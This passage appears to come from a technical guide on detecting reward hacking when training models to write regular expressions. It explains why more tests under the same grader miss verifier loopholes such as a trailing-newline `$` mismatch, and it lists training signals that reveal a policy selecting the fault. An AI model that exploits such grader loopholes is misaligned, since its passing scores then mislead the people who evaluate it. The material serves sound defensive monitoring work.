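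### Why more tests under the same set-up don't help

A developer might hold back 1,000 tasks and score the trained policy on them with the same grader. This reveals patterns that fit only the training strings, such as `^(12345|00000)$`. Like adding more negative strings, it can't reveal a set-up mismatch, because it doesn't test what the pattern accepts in the target.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer. They compare two worlds with the same verifier, one in which all accepted answers are correct and one in which some are wrong. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients recorded during training have the same distribution in both, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two worlds, even with more results from the same verifier.

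A monitor needs outside information about correctness, which can come from running the pattern on the target or from a rule written by someone who knows that the target's `$` allows a newline. In the digit-replacement experiment, checking a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and adjusting the training accordingly raised the final accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2%. Such checks take a lot of work when a person has to make them, but for a regex, the target's engine can run them.

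Testing on new tasks may also miss a fault if the score combines different kinds of error. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padded model on real access-control policies it had never seen. It had the highest overall score of any version because it cited nearly every relevant fact, although its citations were tied for the least precise. Likewise, a regex can score well on the total number of strings it handles correctly but fail on every string with a trailing newline. The developer should report results for each kind of altered string separately.

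### What to monitor during training

The most direct sign that training is selecting the loophole is a grader reward that rises while the score under the target set-up stays flat. The developer can check for this by running a sample of the policy's patterns under both set-ups at regular intervals and recording the two scores. EleutherAI logged the difference between a secure and an insecure verifier in the same way.

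A widening gap doesn't by itself show that training selected the fault. If nearly every pattern ends in `$`, a better pass rate raises the grader's reward and leaves the target's score near zero, even though the habit hasn't changed. The developer therefore also needs the faulty share among passing patterns:

| Grader reward | Target score | Faulty share of passing patterns | Likely explanation |
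|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | steady | The policy is learning the task |
| rises | flat near zero | steady near 100% | An old habit, now in more passing answers |
| rises | flat or falling | rises | Training is selecting the fault |
| steady at its maximum | falls | rises | The policy is drifting after the reward stopped guiding it |

The last row can occur because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. In one experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a verifier that checked only the final decision gave no useful signal in 137 of 150 steps. On the second implementation, one run with this verifier lost as much true score as a run that learned to pad its answers. The target therefore still needs checking even when the reward is perfect.

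The faulty share should be calculated for each task and then averaged, rather than calculated once for all passing patterns together. Suppose 10% of the passing patterns for an easy task are faulty and 50% of those for a hard one. If the pass rates are 80% and 20%, the combined faulty share is 18%. If training raises both pass rates to 100%, the combined share rises to 30%, although neither task's share has changed. The average over the two tasks is 30% both times. Hard tasks also deserve a separate look, because Helff and colleagues counted 40 listed answers in the easier half of their benchmark and 458 in the harder half.

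If the target searches for a match anywhere in the string, a growing share of unanchored patterns is another sign that training is selecting the loophole. This share should be compared with the untrained model's on the same prompts, since that model may already leave out anchors. If 2% of its patterns lack them, a sample of 300 should contain about six. Fifteen in a later sample of the same size would be hard to explain by chance, if the patterns come from different prompts.

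Unusual flags can give an earlier warning because ordinary answers seldom contain them. Examples are `(?m)` or `(?x)` in a task that doesn't need them, a newline setting such as `(*CR)` in PCRE2, and `g` in a JavaScript task that only asks whether a string matches. If the untrained model uses `(?m)` once in 1,000 answers, the probability of finding it in six of 300 independent answers at that rate is less than one in a million. A developer who finds six should run those patterns under the target before training continues, even if the two average scores still agree.
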